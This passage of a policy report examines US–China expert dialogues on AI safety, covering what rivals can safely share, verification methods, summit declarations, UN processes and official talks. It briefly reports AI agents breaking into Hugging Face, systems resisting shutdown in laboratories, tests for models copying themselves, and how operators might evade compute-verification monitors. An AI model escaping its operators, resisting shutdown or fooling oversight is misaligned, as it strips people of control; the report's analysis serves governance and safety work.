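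The UN panel's thematic briefs serve the same purpose. In July 2026 the panel's examples of AI systems resisting shutdown came from laboratories. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer, the panel published a brief on the breach on 21 September, less than three months after its preliminary report. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel added that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents.

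The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer count on being able to steer, restrain or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. This definition would exclude the terrorist's chatbot in the Chinese glossary, which does what its user asks. A panel with American and Chinese members produced this usable definition within months, although its members do not speak for their governments.

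The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version", and Oweke points out that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. Accepting less scrutiny for the sake of speed is reasonable for a recent security breach, because an official needs a good early account more than a perfect one two years later. It would be less reasonable for a slow-moving subject such as AI's effect on employment, where the panel says the research does not yet support a clear conclusion.

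Faster publication also cannot make up for evidence that companies withhold. The panel could assess the Hugging Face breach because it had become public. If a developer in either country contained a similar escape and told nobody, the panel could not assess it.

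## What rivals can discuss without helping each other's programmes

Much of what makes AI safer also helps people build it, and some of it helps people attack it, so scientists at a dialogue have reason to hold back in almost every technical session. A developer that has contained a dangerous agent may have even stronger reasons to say little about it in front of foreigners, because a full account would describe what the agent could do, which weakness it used and how the developer's defences work.

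### How safety talk gives things away

Safety discussions most clearly help a rival's programme when they cover a technique that improves both safety and performance. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. This makes the model less likely to give dangerous instructions, but also easier to steer and therefore more useful. A Chinese laboratory that learned a better version of the method from an American safety researcher would end up with a safer and stronger product. Even interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, seems to have contributed to models that can handle longer texts.

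Participants can also reveal secrets without mentioning them. If someone remarks that a company has just started testing for a certain kind of cyberattack, listeners may conclude that its newest model can probably carry one out. A wrong guess can also do harm, since a government that overestimates its rival may hurry to match an ability that doesn't exist.

Attackers can also learn from these discussions. A detailed explanation of how a company protects its model files would help a thief, even if the company offered it as advice to a colleague.

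Sheehan (2026) argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that a topic shouldn't be ruled out just because discussing it could leak something useful. He thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. The principle is sensible, because a rule against sharing anything useful would forbid nearly all technical safety work. But nobody can measure safety in percentages like his, and a 2 percent gain in capability would matter more in a hacking tool than in a chatbot.

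The United States applied a similar principle in the early 1960s, when it shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises a study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that more complex nuclear safety technologies required closer cooperation and much more trust. Many AI safety methods probably resemble these more complex technologies, because an engineer can't easily explain how to correct a model's behaviour without discussing how the developer trained it.

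### Four research areas and four risks

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and 20 colleagues, 2025) compares four areas of research by whether cooperation could improve the most advanced AI anywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a partner the chance to do deliberate harm. The first two risks differ because a technique that improves everyone's models equally leaves the leader ahead, while one that only the weaker partner lacked narrows the gap.

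| Research area | Advances AI in general | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: ways to check claims about AI systems | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols: written procedures and best practice | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure: shared computers and software | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
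| Evaluations: tests of what models can do | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are the most suitable topic because they mostly consist of what everybody already knows. Rivals could agree, for instance, on what counts as an AI incident and what an incident report should contain. They could even write a standard for protecting model files without revealing their own security arrangements. The danger is more political than technical, since governments and companies have long used international standards to favour their own products.

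Infrastructure is riskier to share because it has so many uses. Researchers could use a jointly owned computing cluster to study deception in large models, but someone could also train a hacking model on it or hide a backdoor in its software. Shared software for running tests carries much less risk, as long as each country keeps its own test questions.

Evaluations are the hardest area to judge as a whole. Sharing a test for false or biased answers reveals almost nothing, but a test for help with cyberattacks may require specialist knowledge about real targets. Testers also need to find out the most a model can do, and the techniques they use can improve the model. For example, asking a model to "think step by step" began as a way to get better answers, and developers have since built the instruction into some products.

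Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols suit rivals best, but they don't advise against the other two areas. Their ratings are their own informed opinions, not measurements, and they did not ask outside experts to score the areas. No cell in their table goes above "moderate", although they describe some tests that a defence ministry would surely rate higher. They also did not assess how much good each kind of cooperation would do. Protocols could be the safest subject partly because participants learn the least from discussing them. Some members of the group help to run expert dialogues, so they have an interest in finding subjects that such meetings can handle. Siddiqui and Conor McGurk worked at the Safe AI Forum, and Yoshua Bengio co-founded IDAIS.

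The same paper shows that American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China passed Britain in 2017 as the most common country of American researchers' foreign co-authors and was still ahead when the data ended. Most American safety papers, however, had no foreign co-author.

These figures come from a database of publications and exclude 2023 and 2024, for which the data were incomplete. The series therefore ends before the first IDAIS meeting and before most of the tightening of American chip controls. It also counts a paper once for every foreign country among its authors. More importantly, it covers only work that researchers on both sides were willing to make public. Co-authorship shows that the two research communities can work together, but not whether they could safely discuss anything they would not publish.

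### Shared worries on paper and in a poll

A subject also has to interest both governments. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues looked for such subjects in the 44 documents they collected in April 2024. They coded each document for risks and preferred kinds of governance, then graded the overlap between the two countries as strong, moderate or weak. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025), an earlier policy paper from the same project, describes the aim as finding the topics with the best chance of "meaningful progress".

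The overlap was weak on privacy but strong or moderate on several other subjects, including algorithms that nobody can explain, unreliable systems, the need to involve many groups in governance, and using AI to improve safety.

Documents are good evidence of what a government is willing to say in public, but "transparency", like *anquan*, can mean different things in Beijing and Washington. The subjects on which the documents agree most are also not necessarily the safest to work on together, because agreement does not show whether joint work would leak knowledge useful to a rival. Both countries want reliable models, for example, but research that makes a model more reliable also makes it a better product and a better component for a weapon.

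The American side of the comparison is also out of date. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025, and his administration's plan of July 2025 praised open-weight models for their "geostrategic value". A later executive order, described in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), set up a framework for companies and the government to manage risks from AI models. In June 2026 the government also ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two of its models, Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. It later lifted the controls on Fable 5 only. Washington now treats some models' capabilities as something to keep from foreigners, so discussing tests of those models in detail is more delicate than it was in 2024.

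In a 2026 poll, Jay Kimmel asked a more practical question. Thirteen respondents rated twelve topics, some taken from the Siddiqui study and others from news coverage of the planned official talks. They gave each topic two scores from 1 to 5, one for the chance that official talks would make progress on it and one for its value in reducing serious risks.

The seven former US officials gave only two topics a better than even chance: nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already reached an understanding, and the use of new AI models to find and fix weaknesses in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful and also thought the topics more urgent.

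When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics led the list:

- the risk that current or near-future models help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- biosecurity controls on models;
- risks from non-state actors;
- nuclear risk.

Of these, only nuclear risk was among the two that the former officials thought likely to succeed. The other three must have been included because they are valuable or because the Track II group was optimistic about their chances.

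Countries can cooperate on software security without sharing models. Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, a model that had found previously unknown flaws in software, and MacCarthy and Schonander want access to American models kept off the agenda. But an American company could use its model to find a flaw in a program that both countries depend on and report it to the volunteers who maintain the program. Chinese hospitals that use the program would then get the repair along with everyone else. The release would need careful timing, because a published repair also shows attackers where the flaw is, and some users take months to install it.

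Thirteen people are too few to support a ranking of the topics. If one of the seven officials had given a topic a 5 instead of a 2, the group's average would have risen by more than 0.4 on a five-point scale, which could easily change the order. With twelve topics, two groups and two questions, there are 48 averages, and some will differ by chance. Kimmel also asked only American officials. A Chinese official might see no hope for a topic that all seven thought promising, or the reverse. The poll is best read as suggestions from thirteen experienced people about where to begin.

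### An example: testing models for biological misuse

Biological misuse is a difficult case because it came near the top of Kimmel's list but is also among the subjects where Bucknall and colleagues see the greatest danger of exposing sensitive knowledge. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) proposes that the United States and China could discuss how to organise a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. Singer says they should not explain how they prompt models to reveal dangerous information, or share the specialist biological knowledge that developers feed into them.

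Suppose a Chinese and an American laboratory both want to know whether a model would help a beginner make a dangerous pathogen. The Chinese laboratory gives its model an exam and reports that it answered 80 percent of the questions correctly. The American laboratory gives two groups of beginners a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills. One group may use the model and the other only a search engine. Thirty percent of the first group succeed, compared with 10 percent of the second.

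Neither laboratory can tell from these numbers which model is more dangerous. The Chinese test measures what the model knows, while the American test measures how much it helps. A model could pass the Chinese test and still be useless to someone with no laboratory experience. The laboratories could resolve this by sharing how their tests are designed without sharing the contents.

| Part of the test | What they could share | What they should keep back |
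|---|---|---|
| Task | Whether it measures knowledge or practical help, and how many people took part | Questions about real pathogens, and the answers |
| Attempts to defeat safeguards | Whether testers tried, and for how long | The prompts and retraining methods that worked |
| Result | Whether a released model was below, near or above an agreed threshold | Scores of unreleased models, and the steps where the model helped most |
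| Response | Whether the developer delayed or restricted the release | How its filters recognise a dangerous request |

The second row matters especially for open-weight models, because their safeguards are easy to remove and a test with them switched on would badly underestimate the danger. If the American laboratory learned that its Chinese counterpart tested the model only with its safeguards on, it could recommend removing them first without explaining how to do so.

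The Chinese laboratory would learn that adding a comparison group to a test lets it measure how much danger a model adds, rather than just give the model a score. The Americans might learn that a cheap examination can identify the few models that justify an expensive trial with people. Each would also find out how seriously the other takes the problem. Sheehan argues that conversation often makes it obvious whether the other side has thought about a risk. He says such talks should build confidence in the other side's understanding, not in its intentions. Someone who has run one of these trials can describe what went wrong, and those details are hard to invent.

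A common reporting format would make later results easier to interpret. Singer notes that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluation results similar to his company's. This is encouraging, but the models could be alike or both teams could have missed the same thing, and only comparing their methods could show which.

Guest and Williams would be more cautious about biology. They recommend that Track II meetings discuss the technical details of tests for evasive abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself to another server, but not those of tests for offensive abilities. They reason that testers often have to strengthen a dangerous ability to measure it. A rival could use the same method to build a weapon, but would gain little from a model that escapes its own operators. Even tests for evasion carry some risk, because a method for measuring how well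 a model acts on its own can help developers build better agents.

Although what remains is arguably mostly public already, laboratories' papers on their test designs seldom describe which methods they tried and abandoned, or which ones they trust enough to delay a release based on the results. Participants could discuss those choices without revealing any prompts. Singer wants the American government to work closely with the companies on what to reveal, because they know best which details are sensitive, while remembering that the companies have interests of their own. Whoever decides will have to do so before the meeting, because a scientist in mid-conversation is badly placed to judge whether an answer reveals too much.

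### Why verification is a popular subject

In Venice, the IDAIS scientists called for research on verification, and Casper and Mindermann include some verification methods among the work that competitors could share. A government is unlikely to restrict its own developers if it suspects that its rival will secretly carry on.

Research on verification also helps a rival's programme less than most technical work. A method that proves how much computing power a company used to train a model doesn't make the model better. Rivals have a particular reason to do this research together, since a monitoring device designed only by Americans would look like a spying device in a Chinese data centre. In the Joint Verification Experiment during the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists worked on methods for checking limits on nuclear tests, which helped the two governments make progress on arms control.

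AI is harder to inspect than nuclear material, though. Inspectors can measure whether uranium is enriched enough for a bomb, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that a forbidden calculation leaves no physical trace on the computers that ran it. Inspectors would need records of what the computers did, which the owner would have strong reasons to keep secret.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks. Inspectors must confirm that the declared models came from the declared data and code, that the models pass the tests the agreement requires, that known data centres did no other work, and that there are no hidden data centres. The evidence could come from six sources: security features in the chips, devices that record the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use,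 whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) shows how one part of this could work. A device on the data centre's outside connections computes a hash of everything that goes in or out. A hash is a short code that changes if anybody alters the data. The inspectors receive only the hashes, so they can't read the operator's secrets. Later they pick some hashes at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the calculations and checks them against what the operator declared.

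If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the inspectors check *k* of them at random, they will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96 percent chance of finding one, however many records there are. But if the operator needs to falsify only one record in a million, 3,200 checks have about a 0.3 percent chance of finding one. The method therefore works best against large violations, such as secretly training a big model.

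The device doesn't need a processor that both countries trust, which is useful because no known test can fully rule out a hidden flaw in a chip. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration model would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. But they leave several of the hardest problems to others, and most of these appear in Baker and colleagues' list of what researchers still have to develop:

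- a way to repeat a calculation reliably, since the same model can produce slightly different results from the same input;
- tests that detect code or data designed to fool the inspectors when they repeat only part of the work;
- secure computing facilities that both countries can guard and trust;
- tamper-proof enclosures and sensors, along with reliable estimates of how much power a declared task should use;
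- a way to check that a finished chip matches its published design.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) detected nearly all hidden training on a single chip from the electric current the chip drew, but the method could fail unnoticed if the operator had corrupted the recordings used for comparison. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists a less developed scheme in which several parties would have to approve a training run with cryptographic keys, but nobody has built a prototype.

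Researchers differ on how soon governments could verify agreements about AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that checking many kinds of agreement is probably feasible even at short notice, given strong political will and some cooperation from the countries under inspection. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until research has advanced considerably. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need much less preparation, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. These methods would probably work less well in China, where an engineer who reported to foreign inspectors would take a far greater risk.

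Joint research on verification also carries risks. Inspectors who visit a data centre see how its owner protects it, and a partner who helps write the monitoring software could hide a flaw that lets their own country cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the software in public and paying outsiders to find such flaws. This would also suit a Track II group, since scientists could work on ordinary chips and published models without asking a company for its secrets. However, anyone who helps design a detector also learns what it cannot detect, and publication would reveal that to everyone else.

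The subject also touches the dispute over chip exports. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could check how buyers use exported chips, it might not need such sweeping bans, which would appeal to Chinese companies. But a device that reports on Chinese data centres could also be used to enforce the bans. Chinese participants would want to know which purpose their American colleagues intended, and the Americans might not be able to promise how their government would use the results.

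Even a complete system would cover only part of the danger. Baker and colleagues designed theirs for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users. It could show whether a large developer had tested its model before release, but it would not detect a criminal gang running a downloaded model on a few rented machines.

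## How expert dialogues differ from AI summits and UN processes

Since 2023 governments have discussed AI risks at a series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain, at a new United Nations dialogue and at China's World AI Conference. Some governments also run institutes that test models. Expert dialogues deal with many of the same dangers but work quite differently. Scientists can design ways to check what happens inside a data centre, for example, but only governments can let inspectors in.

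| | Expert dialogues | AI summits | UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | None; participants speak for themselves | Governments speak officially, but their declarations do not bind them | A General Assembly mandate to exchange experience, with no power to make rules |
| Membership | Usually a few dozen people whom the convenors choose | Governments and companies that the host invites | All 193 UN members, plus companies, researchers and civil society |
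| Secrecy | Mostly private, often under the Chatham House rule | Private negotiations, public speeches and texts | Public speeches and written submissions |
| Speed | Days for a statement, years for a glossary | One summit every six to twelve months | Nearly two years from the first commitment to the first session |
| Subject matter | A few dangers, sometimes including military ones | Frontier safety at first, then mainly adoption and investment | Almost everything, from computing power to children's rights |
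| Output | Statements, definitions, proposals | Declarations and voluntary company pledges | A summary by the co-chairs |
| Follow-up | Up to the convenors and their funders | Up to the next host | One more session, in May 2027 |

The most important difference is authority. Whether a government signs a declaration tells other governments something about its policy, while a scientist's signature shows only what that scientist thinks. Governments therefore bargain over each word or stay away, but experts can agree on much stronger language because they don't speak for their governments.

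In private, experts also make criticisms that a diplomat would be unlikely to make from a summit stage. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises, without naming speakers, an expert meeting that the Brookings Institution and a European think tank held under the Chatham House rule in July 2026. Speakers dismissed China's new AI organisation as largely an optics exercise, and several questioned what an American initiative on technology supply chains had to offer its members.

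Summits are better than expert dialogues at attracting companies. In June 2026 the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, had a working lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers. The companies sent executives rather than engineers, whom the expert dialogues also lack.

### Four summits, four different texts

| Summit | Main text | United States | China | Place of frontier safety |
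|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Declaration by 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | The main subject |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministerial statement by 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Attended, did not sign | Central, with a promise of shared risk thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI | Did not sign | Signed | One aim among many |
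| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration with 91 endorsements | Signed | Signed | Absent |

The first text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or accidental. It singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and mentioned problems of control. It is the only one of the four main texts in which both the United States and China acknowledged such dangers from frontier AI.

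The commitments made at Seoul were more detailed. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the signatories agreed to work out when a model's abilities would pose "severe risks" without safeguards. Their examples were a model helping with chemical or biological weapons, or evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself. Chinese officials joined the discussions, but China is not listed as a signatory, and the announcement gives no reason.

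The governments meant to develop proposals for these thresholds by the next summit, but France, which hosted it, had other priorities. Down To Earth's *AI Action Summit* reported that the Paris meeting sidelined discussion of AI risks. China and more than 50 other countries signed the final statement, while the United States and Britain did not. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill of Reuters reported that the United States gave no immediate explanation and that a British spokesperson cited the national interest.

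The New Delhi summit moved further from the original subject. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) refers to "security" but never to "safety", a distinction that would disappear in a Chinese translation using *anquan*, which means both. It mostly "takes note" of voluntary projects for sharing AI tools, training workers and saving energy. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the American think tank IAPS, points out that the declaration leaves out frontier AI, although executives at the summit were predicting human-level AI within a few years.

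Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Perrigo, *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, 2026). The United States endorsed the declaration anyway. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reads this as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global structures. That seems right, but the endorsement is weak evidence because the declaration required so little of anyone. China sent a vice-minister and a smaller delegation than it had sent to Paris, possibly because the summit fell during the Chinese New Year holiday.

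The summit declarations gained endorsements as their safety content shrank. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) counted more than three times as many endorsements as the Bletchley declaration had received. Part of the increase came from India inviting far more countries than Britain had. Still, the only two declarations that both the United States and China signed were Bletchley's, which stated general principles, and New Delhi's, which avoided safety. China did not sign the Seoul text, in which governments tried to define severe risks.

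Company pledges changed in the same way. In Seoul, 16 developers from several regions, including China, promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back models whose risks they could not keep within limits. IAPS notes that several have still not published their frameworks. In New Delhi, companies pledged to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages.

Switzerland will host the next AI summit and could put frontier safety back on the agenda, but previous changes of host show that one summit can do little to bind the next. Nobody was obliged to finish the thresholds from the Seoul summit, whereas the Brookings and Tsinghua teams keep revisiting their definitions.

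### The UN Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, in the resolution that also set up the scientific panel. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describes the Dialogue's task as exchanging best practice, sharing national experience and building common approaches. The first session took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that 163 countries sent delegations and more than 3,000 people took part.

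This breadth answers one complaint about expert dialogues. Countries with no signatory at any of the first three IDAIS meetings had a seat in Geneva, and some participants in the July expert meeting saw it as the first real chance for governments of developing countries to influence global AI policy. But an official seat does not guarantee that a country's experts can attend. African representatives complained that their experts are often refused visas for such meetings (Richardson, 2026, *The First UN Global AI Dialogue*).

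Breadth also makes it harder to concentrate on frontier AI. Before the session, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (helping poorer countries develop and use AI) first, while most other groups put safety first. A dialogue among safety researchers would probably not reveal this disagreement. Warnings about superhuman systems can seem irrelevant to a country with few computers and hardly any AI specialists.

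The co-chairs' summary reflects the governments' priorities. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement:

- AI has great promise for development as well as wide-ranging implications that countries must weigh.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries benefit.
- Governments must protect human rights, and children in particular.
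- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Few governments would object to anything on the co-chairs' list, and none of its items sets out when a developer should stop. According to IISD, a sustainable development think tank, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as his four priorities, but the co-chairs did not include red lines.

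China used the session to talk about development. Its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, spoke on bridging AI divides, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). The subject suits China, which offers poorer states cheap open-weight models and wants their support at the UN.

The United States had opposed the process from the start. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that the United States objected at a Security Council debate the day before the dialogue's launch in September 2025. According to the United Nations, the American representative accused the UN of overreach in February 2026 over both the Global Dialogue and the scientific panel. Washington still sent a White House adviser to Geneva, who spoke about adoption and growth. The adviser, according to Richardson's notes,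 wanted governments to treat industry as a full partner because companies often understand AI development better than governments do.

At the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, President Trump dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Three days later, the White House announced its regular AI dialogue with China. The administration therefore objects to a world body with authority over American companies, but not to talking with Beijing. An expert group with no authority avoids this objection, which helps explain why it can survive while multilateral talks struggle.

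The Global Dialogue may not last long either. Its second session is due in New York in May 2027, and participants in the July meeting noted that it has no mandate to meet after that.

### Shanghai and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Ten days after the Geneva session, China opened its World AI Conference in Shanghai. The conference is part trade fair and part diplomatic meeting. Organisers expected over 140 forums and more than 300 product launches. Xi Jinping gave the keynote address, and the guests included Guterres, the president of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand.

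Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) carries the official outcome. Most of its 15 points are about innovation, data, energy and development. Four, however, deal with security, and they go further than anything in the New Delhi declaration:

- AI must always remain under human control.
- Leading companies should develop frontier models with prudence and fit them with guardrails.
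- AI agents need clear limits on what they may decide, and their behaviour must be traceable.
- Countries should set up global mechanisms for managing crises, as part of the effort to stop terrorists and criminals from misusing AI.

The last of these is close to what the IDAIS scientists had asked for in London three months earlier. But a chair's statement is the host's account of a meeting, so no other government had to agree to it. The statement would be useful to an American expert preparing for a dialogue because it shows what China is willing to publish under its own name.

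The conference also produced the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang had proposed in Shanghai in 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026. WAICO will have its headquarters in Shanghai and is open to every country. Its main purpose is to help developing countries build AI and learn to govern it, and it is not an inspection agency.

No Western country signed. The United States has mostly responded with competing offers. In New Delhi, Kratsios promised partner countries American chips and models that they could run under their own control. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, had 24 signatories by the end of June. Several participants in the July expert meeting feared that Pax Silica and WAICO would split the discussion of AI governance into two camps.

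Having two camps is a practical problem for safety because neither WAICO nor Pax Silica includes both the American and Chinese governments. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, neither body would give the two governments a shared forum. The UN includes both, but its dialogue meets at most once a year and was not designed for emergencies.

### The institutes that test models

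Since late 2023, several governments have set up AI safety institutes, whose technical staff test advanced models, sometimes before release. The institutes cooperate through an international network that does not include China.

The split goes back to Bletchley, where China signed a declaration promising an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier safety. The next day, a smaller group of governments, not including China, met ten companies to discuss safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists eleven governments, counting the European Union as one: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Six months later, the same eleven backed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by South Korea's presidential office. *The Seoul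 Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian government, welcomed that statement and promised to support networks between the institutes.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. In February 2025, Britain's institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" to emphasize crime and threats to the state. In June, the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose duties included assessing the AI systems of foreign adversaries. In December, the network itself became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

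Testing continued after these changes. CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in May 2026 it announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before deployment. Every member can also support good measurement, whatever it thinks of the word "safety". But CAISI is an American agency whose job includes judging Chinese models as a rival's products, so it is an awkward partner for Chinese testers. Its standing is also uncertain, because a June 2026 executive order on access to frontier models gave the lead to the Treasury and two security agencies and left CAISI's parent body with a consulting role.

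The governments in the network have understandable reasons to keep China out. Their institutes see unreleased models, and their tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons could help an attacker. China also had no obvious body to send until February 2025, when the China AI Safety and Development Association, a group of existing Chinese institutions, presented itself at the Paris summit as a counterpart to the institutes abroad.

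Excluding China has drawbacks, however. If testers in London discovered that retraining a popular Chinese open-weight model for a few hours made it give useful help with a pathogen, they could tell their American and Japanese colleagues through the network. But the people best able to fix the next version work in China, and the network has no routine way to reach them. Britain could try its bilateral AI dialogue with Beijing, but a diplomatic meeting is a slow way to report a technical fault. Chinese laboratories that test American models are also left out when the network's members compare methods.

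This is the clearest case of governments leaving a gap for unofficial contact to fill. At the Singapore conference in May 2026, staff from several of the network's governments met people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. In July, at a UN event in Geneva, the academy also launched an initiative inviting organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation tools.

Researchers at such meetings can compare how they design tests and explain why a result surprised them. They cannot grant access to an unreleased model or pass on a classified finding, and a professor's warning has no official status. Unofficial contact can therefore replace the network's scientific discussions fairly well, but not the access it provides.

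### Experts, summits and the call for red lines

Experts and summits influence each other's agendas. The first IDAIS statement came out the day before the Bletchley summit opened. The Bletchley governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and governments in Seoul resolved to support further editions. The examples of severe risk given in Seoul resemble three of the red lines IDAIS had published two months earlier, on weapons, deception and self-copying. This does not prove that the scientists persuaded anyone, since many other researchers were warning of the same things.

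Governments can ignore the work they commission. The second edition of the report, whose backers included India and China, appeared about two weeks before the New Delhi summit, but the summit's declaration omitted frontier AI.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a public appeal of September 2025, is the best test of what experts can obtain from governments. It asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". Unlike most expert appeals, it set a deadline, so anyone can check whether governments met it. CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026* names Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba among the signatories, alongside Nobel laureates and former heads of state.

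As of early December 2026, with less than four weeks left, governments have reached no such agreement, but the idea has gained official supporters. After Guterres endorsed red lines in Geneva, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for them in September, along with independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026).

Later that month, a group of national leaders issued a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which cites AI systems that had bypassed testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission supported the appeal, and that it asks for mandatory testing and raises the possibility of an international oversight body. Mandatory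 testing would go well beyond the American approach, since the June executive order set up a voluntary framework and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing.

In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, which commits them to shutdown mechanisms, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The French safety group CeSIA, one of the organisers of the red lines appeal, objected that the text has no means of enforcement. CeSIA is right by the standard of the appeal, which calls for an enforceable agreement between governments, because the Paris Call is a voluntary pledge by four companies.

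On 23 November Guterres closed a special summit on AI safety in Barbados by asking countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted credible ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The summit's call to action asked governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries.

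If governments meet the new deadline, their framework will come almost a year after the deadline in the appeal, and it might not contain red lines. The experts who met in July had already doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond when an open-weight model causes an incident.

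## The official US-China talks and the planned incident channel

The American and Chinese governments have held two rounds of official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. After the second round, they announced a regular dialogue and an incident channel for warning each other of a serious AI accident or attack. As of mid-November, they had published almost nothing about how the channel would work.

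### Geneva, May 2024

The Americans sent technical experts to Geneva, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. The Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Singer writes that the Americans wanted a detailed conversation about the most extreme risks, while the Chinese hoped to get the export controls lifted. Neither delegation could answer the other's questions, because the American technical experts had no power over export controls and the Chinese officials couldn't explain how their country's laboratories test models for dangerous abilities.

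MacCarthy and Schonander also blame this mismatch for the talks' drift into politics and trade, but they say the meeting was about military uses of AI. Specialists in Washington therefore disagreed about the meeting's purpose two years later.

The two delegations never met again, although Biden and Xi reached their understanding on nuclear weapons that November.

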